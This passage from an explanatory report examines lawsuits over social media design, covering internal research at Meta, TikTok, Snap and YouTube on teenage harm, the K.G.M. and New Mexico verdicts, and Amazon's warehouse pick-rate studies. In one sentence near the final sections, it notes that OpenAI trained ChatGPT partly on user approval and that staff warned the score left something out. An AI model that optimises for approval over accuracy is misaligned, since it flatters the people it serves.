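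The brief mixes findings, opinions and argument. The findings include the results of a survey of 20,000 people. The opinions include one Meta researcher's written remarks to another that "IG is a drug" and "We're basically pushers". The claim that Meta "lied to Congress" is the lawyers' own summary.

### What Meta's feeds maximised

Like the formula in the leaked TikTok documents, Meta's ranking software scores posts using predictions such as how likely a user is to watch more than 95% of a video. One employee wrote that the core system was "literally just mathematically optimizing" for impressions and sessions (visits to the app) for all users, including teenagers. Meta's own expert witness on algorithms did not dispute that its ranking systems use engagement objectives. According to a Meta document cited in the districts' brief, users spent 40% more time in the app each day after the company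 replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one.

It is less clear whether Meta also gave its staff targets for time spent. Zuckerberg has told Congress three times that he does not give his teams goals to increase it. The districts cite a 2017 Instagram goal of 28 minutes, and a later plan for daily users to average 40 minutes in 2023 and 46 in 2026. The plan's projections may not have been instructions to teams. But a 2014 list of goals included raising time spent by 5% in half a year, and Zuckerberg commented that time spent concerned him most. That list is years older than the testimony, so its weight as evidence depends on whether Meta had stopped setting such goals by the time he testified.

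### The Haugen documents

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly comments and conversations among friends and family. The company said this would be better for people than passive scrolling. In Haugen's documents, some Facebook staff warned that the new ranking weights rewarded outrage, because people comment a lot on posts that make them angry.

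In the litigation record, one employee pointed out that Facebook's ranking system gave an anger reaction four times the weight of a like, even though Zuckerberg had suggested using it to show dislike of a post. Users who clicked the angry face to complain about a post would therefore see more posts like it. An Instagram presentation described meaningful interactions as "highly related to harmful content", because clicks, likes, private shares and comments were correlated with sexually suggestive posts and hate speech. A feed that rewards those actions will tend to spread such posts. Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero in 2020 but left the rest of the objective in place.

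The best-known Haugen documents are about teenagers and body image. After surveying 22,410 users, Instagram's researchers wrote on a slide that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". Another presentation worded a similar result more carefully: 32% of teenage girls said Instagram worsened bad feelings they already had about their bodies. If only girls who had felt bad about their bodies were asked, and they were half of all girls, the figure would be 16% of all girls. Meta replied in 2021 that on 11 of the 12 problems in its research, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The reply is fair about the slide's wording, but it does not account for the one exception, which was body image.

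A separate survey covered 2,503 users aged 13 to 17. One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among those who had wanted to kill themselves, 6% said the feeling started on Instagram. That answer is alarming, but it is weak evidence of cause because people often cannot tell where a feeling began.

Meta had not published these surveys when they leaked. After the leak, it released the slides with notes that played down their conclusions, according to the districts' brief. One of the researchers testified that the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing".

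Another team built software to recognise posts likely to make people compare their looks unfavourably with others'. For 10% of teenagers, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations on Instagram's Explore page. The feed could have used these predictions as a penalty or constraint, to recommend fewer such posts to teenagers at risk. A former employee testified that Mosseri did not approve the project. Because of Section 230, the districts use that decision only as evidence of what Meta knew and intended, not as a basis for liability.

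### How many people had lost control?

Meta's researchers used the term "problematic use" for what many outsiders call addiction. Under one internal definition, a person had to report two things "very often" or "all the time": guilt or a lack of control over their use, and harm to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. The districts' brief describes several large studies of this and related problems.

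| Year | Who answered | Result | What Meta did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users, matched with a month of data on their behaviour | 3.1% severe problematic use, 55% mild | Staff sent it to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer; Meta published 3.1% as an upper bound |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% problematic use | Did not publish it |
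| 2023 | 4,000 US teenagers, in a study planned to run for a school year | Early results: 37% paid little attention to how they used Instagram, 28% had trouble controlling it | Did not publish it |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | Nearly 40% of the teenagers paid little attention to their Instagram use, 20% had trouble controlling it | Did not publish it |

The researchers had rewritten their questions to match the format of mental-health scales and had surveyed more countries, so the rise from 3.1% to 12.5% does not mean that the problem quadrupled in a year. The districts call the published "upper bound" false because it left out the 55% with mild problems. Meta could defend it as a limit on severe cases, since a survey without a clinical interview may overcount them, but that defence became much harder to make after the 2019 survey.

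Some of this research reached the company's top executives. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites a 2019 email to Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, that gave statistics on problematic use and referred to "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook harmed well-being. Zuckerberg later admitted under oath that problematic use was a real issue, as staff had told him years before. Asked about the 3% figure, he said "it's millions of people".

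The court also cites a presentation from the 2019 *Instagram Teen Well-Being Study*, in which researchers wrote that "addiction is common on IG" and that older teenage girls were the most likely to experience it. These statements alone are not enough to support a diagnosis of addiction. In another presentation, researchers wrote that teenagers had "an addicts' narrative about their use", meaning they talked about Instagram the way addicts talk.

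A 2023 Instagram presentation reported that 56% of surveyed teenagers found it difficult to manage their time on social media as a whole, not just Instagram. The districts' brief adds that 14% said Instagram made the problem worse, a figure that does not appear in the court's order. The presentation also gave Meta a commercial reason to act, because teenagers whose use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram.

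In December 2020 an economist on Meta's data science team circulated evidence that users had trouble with self-control. A senior colleague with a doctorate in neuroscience replied that some users were clearly addicted and wrote, "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". This is an opinion, though the writer had taught a university course on addiction. A team whose success depends on the number of sessions will tend to keep whatever brings people back, including people who are trying to stay away.

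### Project Mercury

Surveys cannot separate an app's effects from the troubles of the people who use it most. Meta tried to do so with Project Mercury, an experiment it planned in late 2019 with the survey firm Nielsen. It would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while others carried on as usual. Researchers would then compare the groups using surveys, app records and data from people's phones. The researchers called it one of their first causal approaches and thought its design was much better than that of outside studies.

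In pilot tests in 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the company stopped because it had found causal evidence of harm. Internally, Meta said it stopped because negative media coverage had biased the participants. TechCentral.ie's *Meta defends itself against discontinued report showing harm from Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that Meta now denies suppressing the results and says it had concerns about the study.

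The concern is reasonable, because participants know they have left Facebook, and those who have read a lot of bad press about it may expect to feel better without it. But this is true of every experiment of this kind, and Meta could have planned for it. Researchers could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no benefit also improved. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible" to blame the whole effect on the media. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third warned that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it withheld bad results and they later leaked.

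Later published research found an effect in the same direction as the pilot's. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomised experiments run before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first of those weeks. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations.

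An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, which few people would notice. It can still matter across a large population. Suppose 10% of users have severe symptoms, scores follow a bell curve, and leaving Facebook improves everyone's score by 0.06. The share with severe symptoms would then fall to about 9%, which is about 10,000 fewer people in every million.

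Detecting an effect that small takes about 4,400 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards. The districts' account of the Mercury pilot omits the number of participants and the size of the improvement. If the pilot was small, either it found a much larger effect than Allcott and colleagues did or its result was partly due to chance. That uncertainty was a reason to run the full study.

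In December 2020 the US Senate asked Facebook whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered no. The districts call this a lie, but the Mercury pilot alone does not prove it, because the districts do not say the pilot measured teenage girls separately. Meta also had survey research in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. That is closer to what the Senate asked, though it shows what young people believed rather than a measured correlation. A candid answer would have mentioned both the pilot and the survey research.

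### When a remedy cost engagement

Project Daisy was a plan to hide the number of likes on Instagram posts. In Meta's tests, hiding likes significantly reduced how often both teenagers and other users compared like counts. It also cut advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Zuckerberg thought there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes but was not convinced that hiding them for everyone would be positive. Meta shelved the plan in 2020 and offered hidden likes as an optional setting in 2021. According to the districts' brief, 0.72% of users chose the setting after the launch, and 3.48% of young Instagram users turned it on between January 2023 and March 2025.

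This is the closest parallel in the record to the hypothetical company's choice between designs A and B. Meta had tested the alternative, its researchers thought it would help, and managers knew how much revenue it would cost. The parallel is incomplete because Daisy's researchers measured social comparison, not loss of control, and the brief does not give the size of the drop in social comparison. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether 1% of revenue was a high price for the benefit.

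In 2021 Meta introduced "Take a Break", an optional setting that reminds people to stop after a long session. Staff knew that it would work best if it was on by default, but managers would not let them test that version because withdrawing it later would look bad. Meta predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use the optional version, and adoption came to 0.45%. The company announced that over 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be right, since out of 100,000 people, 450 would set a reminder and more than 405 would keep it.

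An earlier Meta tool gave people an inaccurate count of the time they had spent in the app. Staff considered removing it in 2020 but kept it, partly because they feared losing credibility with mental health partners. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Meta's documents supported the states' theory that its time-limit tools were a "public relations stunt", though a jury would still have to accept that theory. One document the court cites suggests the tools served as proof points but did little to change behaviour.

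In October 2019 Meta banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery while it consulted 18 experts, most of whom recommended keeping the ban. In May 2020 Zuckerberg let users create and share the filters again, though Instagram would not promote them in its gallery. Growth was one of the stated considerations. A senior executive whose daughter had needed hospital treatment, in part for body dysmorphia (an obsessive worry about one's appearance), emailed Zuckerberg that the decision was wrong. The email is only a parent's opinion, but it shows that Zuckerberg was told of the objection.

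Meta put at least one safety constraint on its ranking system, with a looser limit for teenagers. Engineers could launch a change that worsened a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, against 0.1% for the general population. Meta's expert agreed that one could plausibly read this as giving teenagers too little protection. There may be an innocent explanation, since measurements of a smaller group vary more by chance and engineers may widen the limit to avoid blocking harmless changes. But ten launches that each used the whole allowance would worsen the measure for teenagers by about 2.4%.

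### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

The evidence on the other three companies is thinner, and their research varied considerably. TikTok's safety staff concluded in 2021 that compulsive use was "rampant" and associated with anxiety and poorer memory. The passages in the districts' brief do not show how much of this conclusion rested on TikTok's own data and how much on published studies. Plaintiffs' lawyers also showed a TikTok document about the app's "slot machine effect" at a hearing in California state court, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*.

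TikTok managers capped how much any screen-time feature could reduce use (the brief redacts the figure), and a planning document for the features included the sentence "Our goal is not to reduce time spent". In 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could bypass it by typing a four-digit code. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had a hard limit of 40 minutes a day for verified users under 14 and blocked them from using the app between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Different rules in China may explain the difference, but TikTok can hardly argue that a firm limit was technically impossible.

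Snap's documents are mostly about a feature called Streaks, which counts the days in a row that two friends have exchanged messages. Its product team called Streaks "accidentally addictive" and "somewhat unhealthy", but also considered them "too delicate to touch" while more than fifty million people had one. In 2018 Evan Spiegel, the chief executive, asked for a plan "to kill streaks" because it was "the right thing to do". Snap kept them, and in 2023 began charging users to restore a lost streak.

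Snap had few findings of harm because it did so little research on the subject. Its head of user research testified that in thousands of projects she had never studied whether people found Snapchat addictive or how it affected young people's mental health. The districts call this wilful blindness. The product team's remarks are some evidence that Snap suspected a problem, but the fact that nobody asked the research team to study mental health is weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than a cancelled study would be.

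In 2018 YouTube staff wrote a presentation, *Double Rainbow*, that listed poor sleep, anxiety, depression and body-image problems among the site's effects on well-being. User surveys suggested that 10% of people aged 13 to 24 habitually watched for two hours a day. In 2021 YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17. This was a substantial concession, since autoplay had produced 16% of viewing time on computers soon after its 2015 launch. The change applied only to teenagers who had logged in and given their true age.

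YouTube came closer than the other companies to limiting its optimizer in response to evidence of harm. In 2021 outside experts warned it that repeatedly watching videos about bodies and looks could harm teenagers, even if each video was harmless. A person who watched one such video had a 45% chance of being recommended two more. In 2022 YouTube presented Project VIBE, which identified these videos and spread them out in recommendations. The project applied only to logged-in users who had declared themselves teenagers, about 3% of daily users. It did not cover Shorts, the format most popular with teenagers, until late 2023.

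YouTube's former head of mental health thought it would probably be unethical to withhold VIBE from some teenagers as a test. This reflected a hypothesis that the ordinary feed was dangerous, which the districts read as an admission. They found no sign that YouTube ever ran a comparison that could have confirmed it. Without such a comparison, the company also cannot show that VIBE worked.

### The companies' replies

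Meta accuses the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations, and some figures, such as the 56% and the "1 in 3 teen girls", do look different in context. But context does not always help Meta, since the court's short extract from the "IG is a drug" chat leaves out the line about being pushers. Outsiders can check some quotations because the plaintiffs filed partly unsealed Meta exhibits in March 2026, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

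A second objection is that most of the studies rely on self-reports. There is no better method for some questions, such as whether users feel out of control. But self-reports are much less reliable about causes, because a teenager may blame Instagram for a low mood that began at school, or fail to connect tiredness with scrolling at two in the morning.

The companies also dispute causation. Meta argues that social media addiction is not an established condition and is not in the two main diagnostic manuals. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this does not settle the matter, partly because one of the manuals dates from 2013. Meta's own research offers it a stronger argument. In 2020 an Instagram researcher proposed a model in which problematic use led to poor sleep and worse mental health, and worse mental health led to more problematic use. If the model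 is right, a simple correlation between heavy use and depression overstates the harm the app causes, although the app still causes some. The companies also point to other causes of distress in the school districts, such as poverty, violence and the pandemic.

Finally, the companies can point to the safety features they have released, including parental controls, time reminders and Instagram's Teen Accounts. Features that are on by default deserve more credit than ones teenagers or parents have to find. Between November 2023 and March 2025, only 0.38% of young Instagram users enrolled in parental supervision.

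### Weak science can still prove knowledge

The large surveys are good evidence of how many people say they have a problem, but poor evidence of what causes it. The Mercury pilot and the Daisy tests are better evidence of cause, but the pilot lasted only a week and the tests measured only social comparison. Allcott and colleagues provide the firmest estimate of what happens when people leave a platform altogether, and the effect they found is small. None of these studies measured whether a different ranking objective would make teenagers less ill.

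The documents are stronger as evidence of what the companies knew. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have done, and a careful company would have tried to find out why 12.5% of people in a survey of 42,000 reported problematic use. Meta ended Project Mercury after a worrying pilot, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it was waiting for better science. On actual knowledge, the 2019 emails show that staff gave Zuckerberg the statistics, but not that he believed the design was the cause.

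Dates and recipients also limit what each document can prove. The 2023 surveys cannot show what Meta knew when a teenager became ill in 2019. An older document may never have reached the executive whose knowledge is at issue. In 2017 a data science intern at Facebook surveyed 1,300 users, built a model and estimated that "nearly 200k people" could be called addicted. The intern asked to discuss the result with Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, but did not get a meeting. Under ordinary imputation, which treats an employee's knowledge as the company's, Meta may have known the estimate from that summer. To prove that Mosseri knew it in 2021, when he told Congress that the research did not suggest Instagram was addictive, the states would need evidence that he had read it.

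## What have juries and courts decided on those documents?

Two juries found against Meta within a day of each other in March 2026. Jurors in New Mexico decided the state's consumer protection case. Jurors in Los Angeles decided whether Meta and YouTube had injured a young woman from Chico, California, whom the court identified only as K.G.M.

K.G.M. said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram at a young age because of how the companies designed them. She had been diagnosed with anxiety and body dysmorphia. Her case was the first of the Los Angeles bellwethers, which are test cases that courts try early to help predict the outcomes of similar cases. Snap and TikTok settled with her before trial.

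### What K.G.M. had to prove

K.G.M. took two claims against each company to the jury: that it was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and that it negligently failed to warn users. Her product liability claims did not reach the jury because the court held that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The ruling made her case harder because she had to prove that the companies had been careless.

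Meta argued that the content K.G.M. viewed had caused her injuries. In November 2025 the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) ruled that Meta could make this argument to the jury but could not use it to avoid a trial. K.G.M. had evidence that features that draw users into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor in her harm, even if the posts also contributed. Plaintiffs reply similarly to the paint-drying objection.

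At the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl told jurors that they could hold the companies liable only for harm from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of the platforms. The features in dispute included Instagram's endless scroll and YouTube's autoplay. AEI, a Washington think tank, objects that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating the two services as defective goods. Kuhl had refused to treat them as goods, but the objection still has some force, because jurors who have spent weeks hearing about a teenager's distress may find it hard to separate the harm caused by a scrolling feature from the harm caused by the videos it delivered.

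Zuckerberg testified for about eight hours on 18 February. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted him with documents in which Meta estimated that, as of 2015, more than four million children under 13 were on Instagram, about 30% of all Americans aged 10 to 12 (*The Lanier Law Firm's Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*). The estimate is good evidence that Meta could foresee young children using the app. K.G.M. also needed expert witnesses on psychiatry and adolescent addiction, because the estimate is no evidence that the app hurt those children.

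The companies relied on K.G.M.'s medical records and on the people who had treated her. According to the Daily Journal's summary of the defence, social media had played only a limited role in her treatment discussions, and nobody had diagnosed her with any addiction. This is a stronger argument than a general dispute about the science, because it concerns what happened to her.

### Seven questions, all answered yes

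The trial lasted almost seven weeks, and the jury reached its verdict on 25 March, the ninth day of deliberations. For each company, jurors answered seven questions, which Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) sets out for Meta. Slightly reworded, they were:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
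3. Did Meta know, or ought it to have known, that Instagram's design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, for minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did Meta know, or ought it to have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did Meta fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have warned of the danger or explained how to use the platform safely?
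7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to every question on the form for Meta and on a matching form for YouTube. According to the Daily Journal, jurors split ten to two on questions about negligence. That is enough in California, where nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case.

Questions 3 and 4 matter most for what the verdict establishes about knowledge. A juror who thought Meta's executives knew what Instagram did to teenagers would have answered yes, and so would a juror who thought they had carelessly failed to find out. The verdict therefore does not establish that Meta actually knew of the danger, and the jury did not need collective knowledge to reach it. The hypothetical company could lose on the same questions even though nobody had read the survey on its shared drive, if jurors thought a careful company would have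 read it.

Question 1 is also broad. Jurors did not have to say which part of Instagram's design or operation was negligent, so we can't tell whether they objected to the endless scroll, another feature or several together. An engineer therefore can't tell from the verdict what to change. In particular, the jury did not find that a ranking objective is negligent if it counts only engagement.

A substantial factor in causing an injury does not have to be its only or main cause, so jurors could accept that K.G.M. had other troubles and still answer yes to questions 2 and 7. They put her damages at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. These percentages divide responsibility between the two companies and do not mean that Instagram caused 70% of her illness. The *Verdict Form* on damages had lines only for Meta and YouTube, with none for Snap, TikTok, school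 or family, and the two figures had to add up to 100%.

### Who at the company acted with malice?

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires a plaintiff seeking punitive damages to prove malice, oppression or fraud, not just carelessness. The proof must be clear and convincing, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" that applies to the rest of the case.

Malice includes both an intention to injure and despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The first hardly fits a company that wants viewing time and has no interest in making anyone ill. Oppression means despicable conduct that puts a person through cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights. Fraud covers deliberate lies and the deliberate concealment of an important fact in order to injure someone or deprive them of property or legal rights.

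Under section 3294, a company also owes punitive damages for an employee's wrong only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised it, approved it afterwards, or knowingly employed someone unfit in conscious disregard of others' safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as people with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy.

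So for punitive damages, courts have to consider again who knew, under a much narrower rule than ordinary imputation. A plaintiff needs evidence about someone senior. It matters little that a data science intern once estimated how many users were addicted, or that one researcher called Instagram a drug in a chat with another. A dry email that gave Zuckerberg statistics on problematic use is stronger evidence at this stage than a much franker memo that only the research team saw.

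In the hypothetical company, the researcher and the engineer are too junior to be managing agents. The vice-president, who decides which design a million teenagers will get, probably qualifies. If the vice-president read the survey and shipped design A without a warning, a jury could find conscious disregard. If the survey never went beyond the researcher, the company might be liable for negligence but owe no punitive damages.

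The K.G.M. jury found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". It answered one combined question for each company, so the form does not record whether jurors found malice, oppression or fraud, or which officer or manager they had in mind. The finding goes further than question 3 because conscious disregard requires awareness of a danger, but it does not specify what the officer or manager was aware of, or when.

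Jurors then heard new arguments on the amount. Kuhl gave them stockholder equity figures for Meta and for Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube.

| | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Stockholder equity | about $217 billion | about $415 billion (Alphabet) |

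As a share of equity, Meta's punitive damages were equivalent to a fine of 97 cents for a person worth $100,000. The jury could have awarded more, but the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Nine times Meta's share of the compensation would be $18.9 million, still less than 0.01% of its equity. The hypothetical company is small and earns about $1.2 million a year more from design A than it would from design B, so a single $6 million verdict would wipe out five years of that gain. The threat to Meta comes from the thousands of similar claims.

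### The June ruling and the appeal

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl for a new trial, and she refused on 9 June, Insurance Journal reported. According to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), she found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the companies.

On punitive damages, the judge found substantial evidence that both companies had wilfully and consciously disregarded the rights and safety of minors, according to *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, from the plaintiff's lawyers at The Lanier Law Firm. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google* describes the finding on YouTube differently, as substantial evidence that it put profits ahead of users' safety. The difference matters because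 a company can put profit first without anyone senior being aware of a serious danger, and section 3294 requires that awareness. In either case, "substantial evidence" means that a reasonable jury could have reached the result, not that the judge would have reached it herself.

Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026)). Lawyers had expected an appeal, and the likely grounds are the arguments that Kuhl had already rejected. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a post on a corporate law blog, predicted that the companies would rely on Section 230 and argue that the evidence linking design features to K.G.M.'s injuries was too weak. Two days after the verdict, the Yale law professor Stephen Carter (2026), in *Social Media's Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, doubted that either March verdict would survive.

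The legal defences probably threaten the verdict more than the challenge on causation does. An appeal court decides for itself what Section 230 and the First Amendment mean, without deferring to Kuhl's reading. On causation, it would ask only whether a reasonable jury could have believed K.G.M.'s evidence, and the trial judge thought it could.

The appeal also matters more to other plaintiffs than the verdict does, because a published decision on Section 230 would bind trial courts throughout California. The verdict binds only K.G.M., Meta and YouTube, and another jury could see the same documents and find for the companies.

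### New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, in a case that did not depend on one person's medical history. The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March (Overturned's *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion*). Jurors found that Meta had hidden the full scope of its apps' harm to mental health, and they set the penalty at $375 million.

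The $375 million New Mexico verdict is more than sixty times the K.G.M. award, mainly because the law measures the two differently. K.G.M.'s compensation depended on what had happened to her. The New Mexico statute allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so $375 million implies at least 75,000 violations. The state did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. The verdict presupposes there was a harm to hide, but it is poor evidence of how large the harm was or how many children it affected.

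A second phase, without a jury, began on 4 May and dealt with the state's claim of public nuisance, a wrong that interferes with the community's health or safety. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the judge likened Meta's platforms to factories. The comparison suits public nuisance law, which can make a factory owner pay to clean up pollution even if its goods are harmless. On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to take measures to protect its youngest users (Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). The payments ordered in the two phases total $942 million.

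The judge declined to make Meta verify the ages of children under 13, though this might have protected them. Fortune (2026) reported two reasons. First, COPPA, the federal children's privacy statute, prevented a court from ordering Meta to collect these children's personal data or track them passively, even to check their age. Second, it would be "inequitable and unduly injurious" to impose verification on Meta and not on its competitors. Instead, Meta must keep improving software that estimates age from signals such as a user's friends and the content they post and view. Those signals also come from watching what users do, so the distinction between this and passive tracking is a fine one.

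Meta lost a much larger case in New Mexico in October, over misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The case did not involve the research on teenagers, but it shows how quickly penalties per violation add up. Jurors counted 43,899,720 wilful violations, which at $5,000 each would have totalled $219 billion. Judge Francis Mathew reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $569 per violation, and the debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). A company's penalty under such a statute may depend less on how much it knew than on whether jurors count a false statement once or once for every user.

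### Cases that ended without a verdict

The federal court in northern California had planned six trials for school districts, starting with Breathitt County in Kentucky, then Tucson in Arizona and Charleston in South Carolina. The first trial was due to open in the week of 15 June 2026. YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled with Breathitt first, and Meta followed within days, the Daily Journal reported. The settlements came to about $27 million. So no jury has decided whether the companies owe a school district for the cost of dealing with distressed students.

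The next trials in Los Angeles also did not go ahead. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. was due in court in the summer. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and R.K.C. then dropped the remaining claims against Meta, which paid nothing.

The second Los Angeles trial, which combined the claims of two plaintiffs, did not get past jury selection. S.J., aged 16, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, had started using social media at 13 and 15. TikTok and YouTube settled early, and Meta settled with S.J. Jury selection began on 28 October with Meta and Snap still in the case. Two days later, Meta settled with K.D.B. on undisclosed terms (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026)). Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due.

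Mark Lanier, who represented both plaintiffs, told CBS News that he believed "this jury would have found the companies' conduct reprehensible". Nobody can check that, because the jury never heard the evidence. People close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company had settled for business reasons. Kitson (2026) points out in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* that settling also kept Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, off the witness stand.

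A settlement doesn't establish what a company knew or whether its product caused an injury. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because seven weeks of testimony would cost more than the settlement even if it won. The cases that settle are not a random sample, so one plaintiff's win in Los Angeles gives little idea of how often plaintiffs would win if every case went to a jury. Bellwether trials are meant to provide that information, and some of it is lost each time a case settles on the eve of trial. If the terms are undisclosed, the public doesn't learn how much the company paid either.

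In August, the states' case against Meta also ended in a settlement, for up to $17.1 billion (Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). The settlement came a day after Mosseri testified, before anyone had decided whether he knew his 2021 denial to Congress was false.

Tucson's trial, due in January 2027, may test the companies' large surveys in a way that K.G.M.'s case could not. A survey seldom shows why one teenager became ill, but a school district sues over its costs across thousands of students and may not have to identify which of them the app harmed. Based on the hypothetical company's experiment, 300 more teenagers would be expected to lose control in a district of 10,000 if all of them used design A rather than design B. The district would still have to prove that those 300 cost it money, and that poverty, violence or the pandemic did not cause the expense.

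## Does the same reasoning reach work quotas, advertising auctions and chatbots?

Companies tune other products besides feeds to a score. Amazon measures warehouse work in items per hour, Meta auctions advertising space automatically, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on its users' approval. Staff at all three companies produced evidence or warnings about something the score left out. Whether the law treats that evidence like Meta's research on teenagers depends on what the system maximised, what the staff had found, who declined to act and why, and which legal claim fits.

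### Amazon's pick rates

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines carry tall shelves to workers called pickers, who take out the items customers have ordered. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, describes software that ranks workers by speed and automatically sends write-ups to the slowest 5%. In October 2020, only workers below half the expected rate got one. Repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal. Amazon replies that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is already achieving. Most workers can therefore meet the expected rate, but it isn't necessarily safe, because it can rise if fear of a write-up makes everyone hurry.

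In the first months of the pandemic, Amazon's injury rate fell 40% below its 2019 level. The company started an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. Its team examined 42 variables in data on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. Two temporary policies stood out: Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slowness and had given them unlimited unpaid time off. In about 2021 another team, Project Elderwand, studied back strain among pickers. The two teams made these proposals, among others:

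| Proposal | Evidence behind it | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause on discipline for slowness | In some warehouses, a worker's injury risk doubled after a first write-up | Refused |
| Test giving workers more time off | Each extra 15 hours went with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury | Refused |
| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift | Muscle and joint injuries halved in a 2021 pilot at one site | Unclear, though some sites now rotate jobs |
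| Wait 10 to 15 seconds before the next shelf arrives | Faster work went with more injuries | Dropped the planned pilot |
| Cap picking at 1,940 items per ten-hour shift | More picks put too much strain on the lower back | Ran a small test, then dropped the cap |

Amazon's leaders turned down Soteria's first proposals in 2020. They asked instead for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time". When Amazon brought back discipline for slowness that October, it wrote up only the slowest 3%, but later returned to 5%.

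Soteria's team then treated injuries as a constraint and looked for the fastest pace that would not increase them. It calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 if Amazon also staffed its warehouses fully, allowed far more unpaid time off and issued many more write-ups. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted this plan. Over the nine working hours in a shift, 341 an hour comes to 3,069 items, 58% more than Elderwand's cap. The gap is so large partly because Soteria aimed only to keep injuries from rising, whereas Elderwand based its cap on how much strain a human back can take.

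Elderwand's estimate of the benefit is also uncertain. The team expected the cap to reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. Pickers averaged 2,398 items a shift, and a cap of 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction, so the team may have assumed that injuries fall in proportion to picks. It reported elsewhere that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the cap would prevent only about 3% to 4% of injuries.

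Amazon says its test showed the measure was ineffective. But the planned test was meant to measure disruption to operations and was too small to show whether injuries fell. An Amazon witness also testified that the software could not enforce the cap. The test is therefore evidence that the software didn't work, but it doesn't show that slower picking would be ineffective.

### Fast workers and frail workers

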